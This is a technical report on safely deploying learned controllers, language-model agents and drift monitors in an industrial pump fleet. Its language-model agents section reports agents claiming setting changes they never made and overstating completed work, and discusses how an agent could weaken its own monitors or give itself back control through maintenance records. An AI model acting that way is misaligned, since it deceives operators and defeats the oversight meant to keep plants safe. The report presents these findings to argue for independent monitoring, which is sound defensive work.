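Gill-Lakhowal points out that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in the air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a collision-avoidance system whose safety controller therefore uses a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. A fleet manager who suspects that a van has a brake fault should likewise wait until the driver has left the motorway before immobilising it.

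For the reactor's cooling pump, the safe action after a bad command is usually to run at full speed. If the model's output suggests that the pump's bearing is about to seize, however, running at full speed could destroy the pump. The fallback then has to start the standby pump, confirm that water is flowing, and only then stop the first pump. The company needs to write down the right action for each situation, including what to do if the standby does not start.

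An action that is safe for one pump may be unsafe for a whole site. Suppose 50 pumps are running at 80% speed when the river warms, and within a minute their monitors switch them all to full speed as a fallback. A pump at 80% speed uses about half its full power, so the site's demand for pumping power roughly doubles. If that trips the main breaker, all 50 pumps stop. The company would have to test the fallback on the whole site, or at least calculate the load and stagger the changes.

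### Learned control in working plants

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) is an early account of a learned system that controlled large equipment directly. In 2016, Google began using a model that recommended settings for the cooling systems in its data centres. Operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 the system was applying them itself.

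The longest-running case found for this report is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes, because conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat. The supplier, Yokogawa (2023), announced that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. This training took place on a simulator.

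In the time between these two, DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran live experiments in two commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the savings, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the fallback.

| | Google's data centres | Two commercial buildings | ENEOS distillation column |
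|---|---|---|---|
| Time in control | Nine months when Google published its results | Two live experiments | 35 days in early 2022, then more than four years |
| Limits | Operators' safety constraints, checked in the cloud and again on site | Comfort and safety constraints | Fixed rules, with the existing alarms and interlocks still active |
| Fallback | The site's conventional rules | The building's existing control sequence, if the model has no safe action | Conventional control |
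| Human role | Operators can take over at any time | Not described in these two accounts | Operators can stop the model |
| Result | About 30% better cooling efficiency than before | About 9% and 13% less energy | About 40% less steam than under manual control |
| Source of the result | Google only | The companies that ran the experiments | Yokogawa and ENEOS only |

All three designs keep a conventional controller ready, and none relies on the learned model as the only protection. Google measured its 30% saving against the data centres' past performance, so changes in weather or equipment could account for some of it. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that an earlier Google claim of a 40% reduction in cooling energy drew criticism because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it. The economics survey does not count Google's system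 as confirmed reinforcement learning, since Google may have used a model to predict the results of possible actions and then picked the best one.

#### What the ENEOS record supports

The ENEOS case is the most useful for the pump company because ENEOS gave the model authority in stages. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which is Yokogawa-sponsored coverage, reports a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. Engineers first trained the model on a simulator and checked its behaviour. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted before the model controlled the valves itself.

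It ran for the first 35 days (840 hours) without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Under the zero-failure bound, the failure rate could still be as high as one every 280 hours, or about 12 days. Four years without a model-related problem would be much stronger evidence, lowering the limit to about one failure in 16 months if the conditions and the model had stayed the same throughout.

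It is unclear whether the model stayed the same. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa claimed that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that began operating in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, or "the same model" may include minor revisions. Anyone relying on the four-year record would need the date of each version and the number of times the model reached one of its limits. The companies' accounts do not include that number.

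Operators had the authority to stop the model but hesitated to use it. A plant employee told Yokogawa that several of them phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they were allowed to stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Waiting for a phone call may do no harm at a slow column with its own safety systems, but the margin at the reactor is three minutes, so the handover there cannot depend on a call.

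#### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Newer results are promising but scarce. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14% to 21% from a learned controller in a working data centre, according to the 2026 digital-twin paper. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports that the two companies began a trial of AI cooling control in July 2026, but it gives no results. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres as still in its early stages.

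Recent research also supports putting limits outside the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a controller that first learned by imitation and then had its unsafe commands corrected before they took effect. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than one that was only penalized for breaking them during training. The imitation may account for some of the difference.

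*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a route to live control similar to the one ENEOS took, but adds a test on real hardware away from the plant and then a silent trial. The pump company could adopt both steps, because a simulator that assumes clean heat exchangers cannot show how the model behaves when they are fouled.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it uses to carry out a task in several steps. For example, it might read sensor data, look up a manual and write a work order. A pump model can only produce the outputs its designers gave it, but an agent chooses which tools to use and in what order.

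Some products already use agents in plants, mainly to inform people. ControlRooms, an American company, launched one in September 2026 with four agents that detect anomalies, suggest remedies, record operators' observations and write summaries for the next shift, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. The company claims to be live at more than 30 plants. Its announcement does not describe any agent as controlling equipment. An agent that writes shift summaries still affects safety, because the next crew may not inspect a pump that the summary leaves out.

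In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) propose using a language model to plan a plant's recovery from faults that its ordinary control logic does not cover. A separate validator, based on rules or a simulation, checks each proposal before the plant carries it out. Like the switching temperature, the validator can become outdated, for example if it simulates a clean heat exchanger when the real one is fouled. Planning also takes time. If a reactor heats by 3 °C a minute, it gets 3 °C closer to its temperature limit while an agent takes a minute to answer.

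#### A live test with a fixed safety layer

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change settings on a real plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The agents had to raise either the humidity or the temperature slightly. Every command went through a fixed safety layer that checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setting, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently made a change, and whether the step and the total change were small enough. The layer then wrote the new value, read it back and recorded it.

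The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. The safety layer refused 25 of their 61 commands, including 15 for settings outside the agent's permission and nine that would have exceeded the limit on total change. That refusal rate overstates how unsafely the agents behaved, because Joo and Kim had deliberately not told them which setting they could change or what its limits were. But the layer did block real attempts to change other settings, which the information the agents had suggested would help.

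The agents' reports were less reliable than their control. In at least four runs, an agent reported changes it had not made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. When it found that the setting had not changed, it attributed this to the plant.

A filter on commands cannot catch this failure, because the agent sends no command to block. If the agent's job had been to speed up a cooling pump as a reactor warmed, it could have reported success while the temperature rose. The plant therefore needs a Simplex-style monitor on the temperature itself, as well as limits on what the agent may change.

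#### Results on AssetOpsBench

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 141 maintenance tasks based on data from four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre. In one task, the agent has to forecast a chiller's energy use for a week, but the chiller was switched off during the preceding days, so the correct response is that the data are insufficient. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks, or 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance. On a separate set of 15 tasks about faults in train compressors, the completion rate was 26.7%.

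Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4.1, so these scores do not measure what agents can do at the end of 2026, but the errors are still informative. Among 881 recorded runs, the team found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. Joo and Kim saw the same kind of error with newer models on real equipment.

Better data can help as much as a better model. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, organised the benchmark's records into a database of equipment, sensors and faults. They had the language model write database queries instead of reading documents, and the score rose from 65% to 82–83%. Their company makes the database. They also report 99% for a program with no language model, but they wrote its rules for these kinds of question, and 53 of its 139 answers did not use the database.

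A contest based on the benchmark tested whether good scores carried over to new types of equipment. Each team's software ran on 11 public tasks and then on 11 hidden ones. In the part that tested how agents carried out a plan, the team with the best public score fell from eight correct tasks to five, while two others rose from five to seven. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.13 between the public and hidden scores and concludes that the public score did not predict the hidden one. With only 13 teams, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.45. The best entries in that part mostly added safeguards, such as a fallback for failed steps, rather than new kinds of agent.

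#### When a component can change its own monitor

Reliability engineering usually assumes that a component cannot alter the system that checks it. A worn bearing, for example, cannot raise its own alarm limit. The assumption also holds for a pump model whose only output is a speed. It may not hold for an agent with general access to a plant's computers, because the agent could change a threshold, restart the monitoring software or mark a sensor as checked. It could do so without intending harm, such as by silencing an alarm that keeps interrupting its task. OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, ABC News reported in October 2026.

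In the FMEA, the detection score for each failure is based on the assumption that the alarm works independently of the failure, so the company has to check which of those alarms the agent could change. The agent could also interfere indirectly. Under the operating envelope, a pump returns to the model's control once a technician has recorded a sensor check, so an agent that can write to the maintenance records could give itself back control of the pump.

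The monitor should therefore run on a separate computer, with passwords that the agent does not have. Nesti and colleagues achieve a similar separation on a single chip by running the monitoring program outside the neural network's software, which the monitor can shut down. The safety layer should keep the log, using readings from the equipment, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Any change to a limit should go through a formal review called management of change. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging industrial advice from language models, also requires this review before deployment.

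The company can check this separation before it approves the agent. An engineer logs in with the agent's permissions and tries to raise the switching temperature, silence an alarm, delete a log entry and postpone the test of the reactor's trip. If any attempt succeeds, the agent has too much access.

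## Monitoring for change, and telling it from a fault

The reactor's independent monitor acts when the temperature is already heading for its limit. The pump company would rather learn weeks earlier that its pumps no longer behave like the ones in the training data. Detecting a change is easier than identifying its cause, because a new product, a repaired part and a developing fault can all look the same in the data. Each calls for a different response.

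The current in a pump's motor might rise by 6% overnight because the site has started making a product that needs more cooling, a crew has fitted a new impeller, debris is clogging the waterbox, or the current sensor has drifted. If the company mistakes the effect of a new product for a fault, it sends a crew to a healthy pump, but if it accepts the effect of debris as normal, nobody is sent to clear it and the model stops flagging the problem.

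| Cause | Typical pattern | Where to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| New product | Every pump on the line changes within the hour | Production schedule |
| Repaired part | One pump changes in a single step when it restarts | Work order |
| Faulty or replaced sensor | One reading moves and related readings do not | Portable meter, record of the sensor version |
| Weather | All pumps on the same river change together | River temperature and level |
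| Developing fault | One pump gets gradually worse | Inspection |

These patterns can mislead. River grass can foul every pump at a site in one night, which looks like an effect of the weather. A crew that misaligns a shaft during a repair causes a step change in the sensor data that the work order seems to explain.

### Three kinds of monitor

#### Checks on sensors

The simplest monitors look for bad data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) groups such problems into missing, stale and inconsistent data. At a pump, these might be a vibration reading that never arrives, a temperature that the plant computer keeps repeating after a network failure, and a pressure that switches from pounds per square inch to bar after a software update.

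These checks should run first, because a statistical test on stale data is worthless. They also point to a cause, which the other monitors rarely do. But, like the input guard described earlier, they miss wrong but plausible values.

#### Tests on the input distribution

The next kind of monitor compares recent inputs with the training data. A common measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. If $F_1(x)$ is the share of training readings at or below $x$, and $F_2(x)$ is the same share for recent readings, the distance is the largest gap between them:

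$$D = \sup_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|.$$

If 60% of the training readings came from river water below 15 °C and only 35% of this month's did, $D$ is at least 0.25.

The usual significance test is a poor alarm for sensor data. With $n$ independent readings and a fixed reference, a difference is significant at the 5% level when $D$ exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$. One reading a minute gives about 43,000 a month, so a distance of 0.007 would trigger the alarm. The test also assumes independent readings, and readings a minute apart are far from independent. The company would do better to measure how much $D$ varied between past months and set the alarm threshold above that.

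Even a small Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can matter. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) trained a traffic-light controller on one hour of traffic at a simulated junction in Utah. They then changed the share of vehicles making each movement, such as turning left. Travel times could be about 50% longer at a distance of only 0.02.

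The distance also compares one variable at a time, so it can miss new combinations of familiar speeds and water temperatures.

#### Tests on residuals

The third kind of monitor watches the normal-behaviour model's residuals. A single large residual may be noise, so engineers look for a run of moderately large ones. The Page-Hinkley test, which goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page, does this by adding up departures from a reference mean $\mu$:

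$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i - \mu - \delta), \qquad \text{alarm if } m_t - \min_{i \le t} m_i > \lambda.$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual, $\delta$ is an allowance for harmless variation and $\lambda$ is the alarm threshold. Subtracting the lowest total so far means that a long healthy period cannot build up credit against a later fault. With $\mu$ fixed at 0, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 5$, the calculation for six readings is:

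| Reading | Residual | Running total | Lowest total so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.5 | −1.0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 6.0: alarm |

The alarm comes at the sixth reading, four readings after the last normal one. A residual that rose to only 0.6 would add 0.1 each time and take 51 readings to raise the alarm, and one that settled at 0.4 would never raise it. A lower allowance or threshold catches smaller faults sooner but raises more false alarms. This test detects only increases, so the company needs a second copy for residuals that fall.

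Many versions of the test replace the fixed $\mu$ with the average of all readings so far. In this example, the fault would raise that average, so the difference would peak at about 1.9 and never reach 5, however long the fault lasted. With 100 healthy readings before the fault instead of two, this version would detect it as quickly as the fixed one. It is therefore weakest just after a restart or repair, when the company has little recent history and good reason to be watchful.

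### Judging residuals by the operating conditions

A normal-behaviour model rarely predicts equally well in all conditions. Suppose a healthy pump has a residual of 1 at half speed and 3 at full speed, and a fault adds 1 to either. A single alarm limit of 2.5 would flag every healthy pump at full speed and miss every faulty one at half speed. A limit of 1.5 at half speed and 3.5 at full speed would separate the healthy pumps from the faulty ones.

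Jensen and colleagues found this pattern in data from a small motor. Their model's area under the ROC curve (AUC), the measure used in the bearing tests, was between 0.86 and 1.00 at each of 14 speeds. It fell to 0.68 when they pooled the speeds. The model could distinguish healthy from faulty at any one speed, but its scores were not comparable across speeds.

Their remedy keeps a separate mean $\hat\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_c$ of healthy scores for each condition $c$, and raises an alarm when a score exceeds

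$$\hat\mu_c + k\,\hat\sigma_c.$$

With limits like these, the method caught 95% of the faulty readings, and 86% of its alarms were correct. It needs the condition to be known and to fall into distinct classes. It also assumes that a machine that was healthy just before the condition changed is still healthy just after. That is doubtful for a pump, since starting up or changing speed puts extra stress on worn parts.

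Separate limits cannot fix a score that ranks faulty machines as more normal than healthy ones. In another test, Jensen's team trained models on a motor with little or no load and then looked for a broken rotor bar at full load. An ordinary autoencoder that used one type of sensor usually made this ranking error, with an AUC of 0.24. The team's own model, which predicts each type of sensor's readings from the others, had an AUC of 0.61.

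### How TARD adapts to new conditions

Loads and temperatures vary continuously, so the company cannot set a limit for every combination. TARD, the method that Sun and Fink built on their division between control variables and sensor measurements, instead corrects the expected readings as conditions change. The control group can include environmental inputs, such as water temperature. The method works like this:

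1. An autoencoder trains on plentiful healthy data. It receives both groups of inputs but rebuilds only the sensor measurements, so an unusual setting does not count as an anomaly by itself.
2. Engineers freeze the autoencoder.
3. A small second network learns, from a limited amount of healthy data in the new setting, how far to correct the autoencoder's predictions.
4. In use, the second network keeps adjusting to new operating conditions, but it receives only the control variables.

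The last step is the safeguard because the network that adapts never receives the vibration or pressure readings in which a fault would appear, so it has less opportunity to learn to treat the fault as normal.

Sun and Fink tested TARD on two datasets from experimental rigs that pump air and water through pipes, one at Cranfield University and one called PRONTO. Researchers had introduced the faults deliberately, for example by closing a valve in stages. The F1 score combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

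| Fault | F1 without adaptation | F1 with TARD | AUC without adaptation | AUC with TARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranfield: air-line blockage | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Cranfield: separator inlet blockage | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Cranfield: open bypass | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| PRONTO: air leak | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| PRONTO: diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

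The PRONTO results are the most convincing. Without adaptation, the model did no better than chance on the diverted flow. A rival method that adapted to all the readings, sensors included, made the air leak harder to find, with an AUC of 0.63. This supports hiding the sensor readings from the part that adapts.

The Cranfield F1 scores make the methods look better than they are. Faults were present for about two thirds of the time in the air-line runs, so a program that flagged every reading would have scored about 0.80. The unchanged AUC suggests that TARD flagged more readings in those runs without separating healthy from faulty any better. Averaging the separator runs also obscures a steady run in which every method did badly, with F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.41.

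A project on sharing knowledge across pump fleets funded the work, but the published tests cover two rigs rather than a fleet. Sun and Fink also set the alarm sensitivity by hand.

#### When nobody measures the condition

TARD can account for a change only if its control variables reflect it. Suppose the pump model's control variables include the speed and the water temperature but not the river level. At a very low tide, the pump has to lift the water further, and its readings move away from the model's predictions. Fouling could move them by the same amount, and no method can distinguish the two cases if its inputs are identical.

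The company could fix this by adding a level gauge. Hand readings of inlet pressure every twelve hours, like Salem's, are too infrequent to follow a tide. Comparing neighbouring pumps would also help, since the tide affects them all, though grass may too. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, and mention background noise as a factor that a machine's sensors may not record.

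A fault can also change a control variable. At Cranfield, the two control variables were the measured flows of air and water into the rig. A blocked air line would reduce the measured air flow, so TARD could treat the blockage as an operator's decision to use less air. This may be why TARD's AUC did not improve for that fault. For the pumps, the model should use the speed requested by the controller as a control variable and the speed the pump reached as evidence about the pump's health.

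### Asking an operator: the rolling-mill study

When the data aren't enough to identify the cause, somebody has to investigate. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system to help an operator decide whether a change is a fault. The paper appeared online in March 2026 but comes from an October 2024 workshop. It concerns a cold rolling mill, in which four pairs of rolls squeeze steel strip to the right thickness.

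The data came from a simulator that the team built with a Polish steel company, using real measurements. Of 10,000 samples, the first 8,000 were from one common product. Then came 500 samples each of a second product, a bearing failure while the mill rolled that product, a third product, and a fourth. Four standard anomaly detectors, trained on the common product, tended to flag the new products as well as the failure.

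The proposed system has three stages:

1. **Detector.** It estimates how far recent motor currents and torques differ from a reference set, using a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and feeds the result into a Page-Hinkley test.
2. **Adaptation.** After each alarm, a classifier that marks samples as normal or anomalous retrains on the new data in batches of 50.
3. **Explanation.** The operator sees a chart of how much each sensor contributes to the classifier's answers, calculated with a common method called SHAP. If a sensor that matters for bearings suddenly contributes differently, the operator checks the raw signals and recent repairs.

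The detector flagged all four changes, 10 to 50 samples late. The longest delay was for the bearing failure, the only one of the four that needed action. On the charts, the contributions of current and torque at the failed stand changed clearly during the failure and much less with the new products. The team also applied another Page-Hinkley test to the charts, in place of a person reading them. This test found the failed stand but also raised what were probably false alarms at two others.

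This demonstration used one simulated failure, and an easy one, since about 77% of the samples were anomalous during it, compared with 6% to 13% for the products. One expert from the steel company confirmed the results, but nobody tested whether operators make better decisions with the charts. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues also list gradual changes as a limitation, and many bearings fail gradually.

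The adaptation stage would be hard to use on the pumps. It needs examples from each new product, marked as normal or anomalous, and it starts before the operator has decided whether the change is a fault. The steel company could avoid many of these alarms by giving the detector its production schedule, because the mill's operators already know which product they are rolling.

### Models that update themselves in use

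A model that keeps learning could adapt to seasonal changes and gradual wear without the supplier having to retrain it. Researchers call this test-time adaptation. Two 2026 studies report large gains from it and some of the clearest evidence of its danger. The two teams overlap, and both studies used a 2.2-kilowatt motor rig.

In *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy on a gearbox from 86.8% to 91.8% by letting their model update itself. But on faults in a motor's bearing balls, four ordinary ways of updating a model lowered its accuracy from 85% to about 79%.

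Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions*, show what can go wrong. Each test began with a healthy motor and introduced a fault 30%, 50% or 70% of the way through. These are the accuracies for a rotor that turns off-centre, under a load missing from the training data:

| Share of healthy readings | Model left alone | Updated on recent readings only | Updated on recent readings and stored originals |
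|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.3% | 48.9% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 52.6% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 87.0% | 69.9% | 99.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse in the third column to the model forgetting its original training. In the last two rows, the updated model scored almost exactly what a program that always answered "healthy" would score, 50% and 70%. A more specific explanation is probably that it had learned the fault as normal. Updating on recent readings worked well for the other two faults they tried, so a company that tested only those would have seen no problem.

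#### Safeguards and their limits

One safeguard is to replay stored original data, as in the last column. Another, used by Liu and colleagues, is to have a frozen copy of the original model select which readings a second, changeable model may learn from. The frozen copy must be at least 90% confident in its diagnosis, and its internal response to the reading must be close to the average for the previous 50. The threshold method of Jensen and colleagues also excludes high scores from learning, and it assesses each reading before learning from it.

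*CANDI* (2026) freezes the detector and updates only a small added module. It still learned from some mislabelled anomalies, although it did better than the method it was compared with. *When Normality Shifts* (2026) treats readings that are probably normal differently from those that are probably anomalous, a distinction that again depends on the model's classification. A new kind of fault that the model classifies as healthy with high confidence could pass such a filter. Liu and colleagues say that their method's ability to recognise unknown faults needs more work.

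Even perfect filtering would not guarantee better detection. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) tested updates that used only readings labelled as normal in the benchmark. These updates improved detection in some cases but not reliably.

Slow faults are the hardest to keep out of an adaptive alarm threshold. Suppose the threshold updates every hour, gives each new reading a weight of 1%, and uses only readings within three standard deviations of the current mean. If wear raises the residual by 0.01 standard deviations an hour, the mean lags it by about one standard deviation. After a month, the residual has risen by seven standard deviations, but an alarm is hardly more likely than on a healthy pump. A fixed threshold would have triggered an alarm about halfway through the month.

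The company should therefore keep the original model running beside the updated one and investigate when their answers diverge. It can also delay updates, for example by holding each month's readings until an inspection has found the pump healthy. But then the model might not learn from April's readings until June. Keeping the readings for use the following spring would solve this, unless that spring is very different.

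Faults in its training data can make a frozen reference unreliable. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) points out that industrial maintenance data may already include unnoticed defects. If one of the supplier's "healthy" pumps had a worn bearing, both the frozen and the updated models may classify that wear as normal.

The evidence does not support unsupervised updating for a model that can stop pumps. The gains come from test rigs with known faults, where a large share of each recording shows a fault. A thousand mostly healthy pumps would provide much less chance to detect the model's mistakes. A more reasonable approach is for software to propose updates and the company to test and approve each one before it controls a pump.

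### Whether accuracy has fallen

A monitor can show that a model's inputs have changed, but the model may still work well. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight. The probability that a model's prediction set contained the right answer fell by less than one percentage point in some tasks and by more than 70 in others. The correlation between the size of the measured shift and the size of this drop was at most 0.19. The true correlation could be much higher, since there were only eight tasks, but the tests did not distinguish the tasks with small drops from those with large ones.

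The direct way to find out is to compare the model's answers with inspections, which may take months. Leest and colleagues propose an estimate for the meantime, called counterfactual testing, which recreates the current conditions in old data for which the right answers are known. For the pumps, it would work as follows:

1. Take past readings from pumps whose condition technicians later confirmed.
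2. Recreate any known data fault in them. If the new sensors read two degrees low, subtract two degrees from the old bearing temperatures.
3. Give more weight to past cases that resemble current conditions, such as a warm river, using only inputs that the data fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its answers with the confirmed ones.

If the model caught 18 of last year's 24 bearing faults from the original readings but only 15 from the altered ones, the company could expect it to catch about 63% of faults on pumps with the new sensor, instead of 75%. The company could calculate this on the day it discovers the sensor error.

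Steps 2 and 3 have to stay separate because low temperature readings can mean either that the bearings are cooler or that the sensors are wrong, and the model makes different errors in each case. Leest and colleagues show this with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. When customers had really become less active, reweighting the old data gave an F1 estimate that was off by only 0.01. When a data fault made active customers look inactive, the same method was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

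Combining the two steps usually gave the best estimates. For the subscription model with missing data, the combined method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. For loan defaults with missing data, however, the combined method's F1 estimate was off by 3.4 points, compared with 2.9 for assuming no change.

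The method can also rank repairs by how much each fault harms the model. In one week of the subscription example, a failed link to the customer database affected many records but had little effect on the model's F1 score, while a change in how the system recorded payment methods reduced it much more. A pump company with ten data problems and one technician could use such a ranking to decide what to fix first.

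These results come from data on customers, taxi trips, loans and similar subjects, with simulated data faults and no data from machines. To use the method, someone must have noticed the fault and recorded how it works. The method also assumes that similar cases still have similar outcomes. A new motor that draws more current when healthy would break that assumption. In the eighth week of the subscription example, cancellations nearly doubled, and the method missed a sharp fall in performance.

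### What conformal prediction guarantees

Some suppliers give a range with each prediction and state how often the truth will fall inside it. Conformal prediction can justify such a statement without assuming a particular distribution or a good model. Suppose the pump model predicts bearing temperature. The company sets aside 99 healthy readings that played no part in training, calculates the size of the error for each, and sorts the errors. If the 90th smallest is 3 °C, the model reports each new prediction as plus or minus 3 °C. If $C(x)$ is this range and $y$ the true temperature, then

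$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, here 10%. A poor model gets a wider range, but the guarantee still holds.

*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the same idea to the control charts that factories use to spot unusual readings. If a new error is larger than all 99 stored errors, its conformal p-value is 1 in 100. An alarm set at that level will flag at most 1% of healthy readings.

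The guarantee requires the new reading and the stored ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A heatwave, a new motor or gradual wear breaks this condition, and the ranges can then fail badly. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that prediction sets for kidney disease, meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, did so for only 22% to 25% of patients from a different population.

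Engineers can repair the guarantee if the mix of inputs is the only thing that has changed. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that they do this by weighting each stored error according to how much more common its conditions are now than in the stored data. The weighting restores the guarantee if they know that ratio exactly, but in practice they have to estimate it. Weighting cannot help if the water is warmer than in any stored reading, or if the motor behaves differently in the same conditions.

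Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average. If a tenth of readings come from warm water and the rest from cool water, ranges that are right 95% of the time in cool water and 45% of the time in warm water still meet a 90% target overall. The company should ask the supplier how often the ranges are right in each condition in the operating envelope.

For bearing temperature, the company can continuously check whether the predicted ranges contain 90% of readings, as they should, because the sensor supplies the measured value at once. If the ranges start to contain only 70%, something has changed, but the cause could be the weather, the sensor or the bearing.

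## Alarm load and the people who check the model

When a monitor raises an alert about a pump, somebody usually has to inspect the pump to find out whether the cause is the weather, a sensor or a bearing. A crew can inspect only a limited number of pumps in a day, and people who repeatedly find nothing wrong tend to stop checking the alerts.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose that five of the company's 1,000 pumps have a developing fault. Each day, the model flags 90% of the faulty pumps and 2% of the healthy ones. If $\pi$ is the share of pumps with a fault, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

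$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi+f(1-\pi)}=\frac{0.9\times0.005}{0.9\times0.005+0.02\times0.995}\approx18\%.$$

Now suppose that a heatwave raises the false-alarm rate to 10% and leaves detection unchanged.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty pumps flagged | 4.5 of 5 | 4.5 of 5 |
| Healthy pumps flagged | 20 of 995 | 100 of 995 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 18% | 4% |
| Work for the crew, at one hour a pump | 24 hours | 104 hours |

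For half the alerts to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.45%.

Published tests can hide this problem because faults make up so much of their data. *Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming* (2026) describes a detector that caught all 17 worn drills in a test but also flagged eight of the 17 when they were healthy, so 68% of its alerts were right. On the pump fleet, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 468 false alerts and five true ones, so about 1% would be right. The paper defends early warnings on the grounds that they prompt a risk-free check. That is reasonable for one drill but not for the pump fleet, because a crew could not check 468 false alerts.

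Field results are rarer, but *M²AD* (2025) tested a learned model on ten months of data from 130 machines at two Amazon warehouses. It reports that only 19% of the alarms from the existing vibration limits were correct at the first site and 23% at the second. When an alert counted as correct only if it came one to seven days before a work order, 35% and 27% of the model's alerts were correct. But the model anticipated only 17% and 45% of the work orders. Work orders are also an imperfect measure, because a correct alert that technicians ignored could count as false.

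The model raised about one alert per machine every two months, and the researchers consider keeping alerts low crucial for gaining technicians' trust. At that rate, 1,000 pumps would still produce about 16 alerts a day. Adding data on each machine's workload and availability to the model's inputs cut false alarms by 16.5% at one site and 12% at the other.

Another approach is to limit how many alerts experts receive. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the French electricity producer EDF that ranks unusual production forecasts and emails experts only the top few each day. This keeps the workload steady when conditions change, but it can leave out real faults. If the pump company inspected 25 of the 104 alerts and the ranking were no better than chance, it would find about one of the five faults.

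### What people do with frequent false alarms

When 4% of alerts are real, a technician who dismisses every alert is right 96% of the time. Dismissing alerts is understandable, but it removes the benefit of the model. If a model detects 90% of faults and technicians investigate only half the alerts, they will find 45% of the faults.

Hospitals have measured alarm load more than industry has. *Veritas-RPM* (2026) cites studies in which 74% to 99% of alarms from patient monitors required no action. It also cites a study in which clinicians in some settings overrode more than 90% of alerts from software that advises them. The override rate alone does not show that the clinicians were wrong, since most of the alerts may have been unnecessary.

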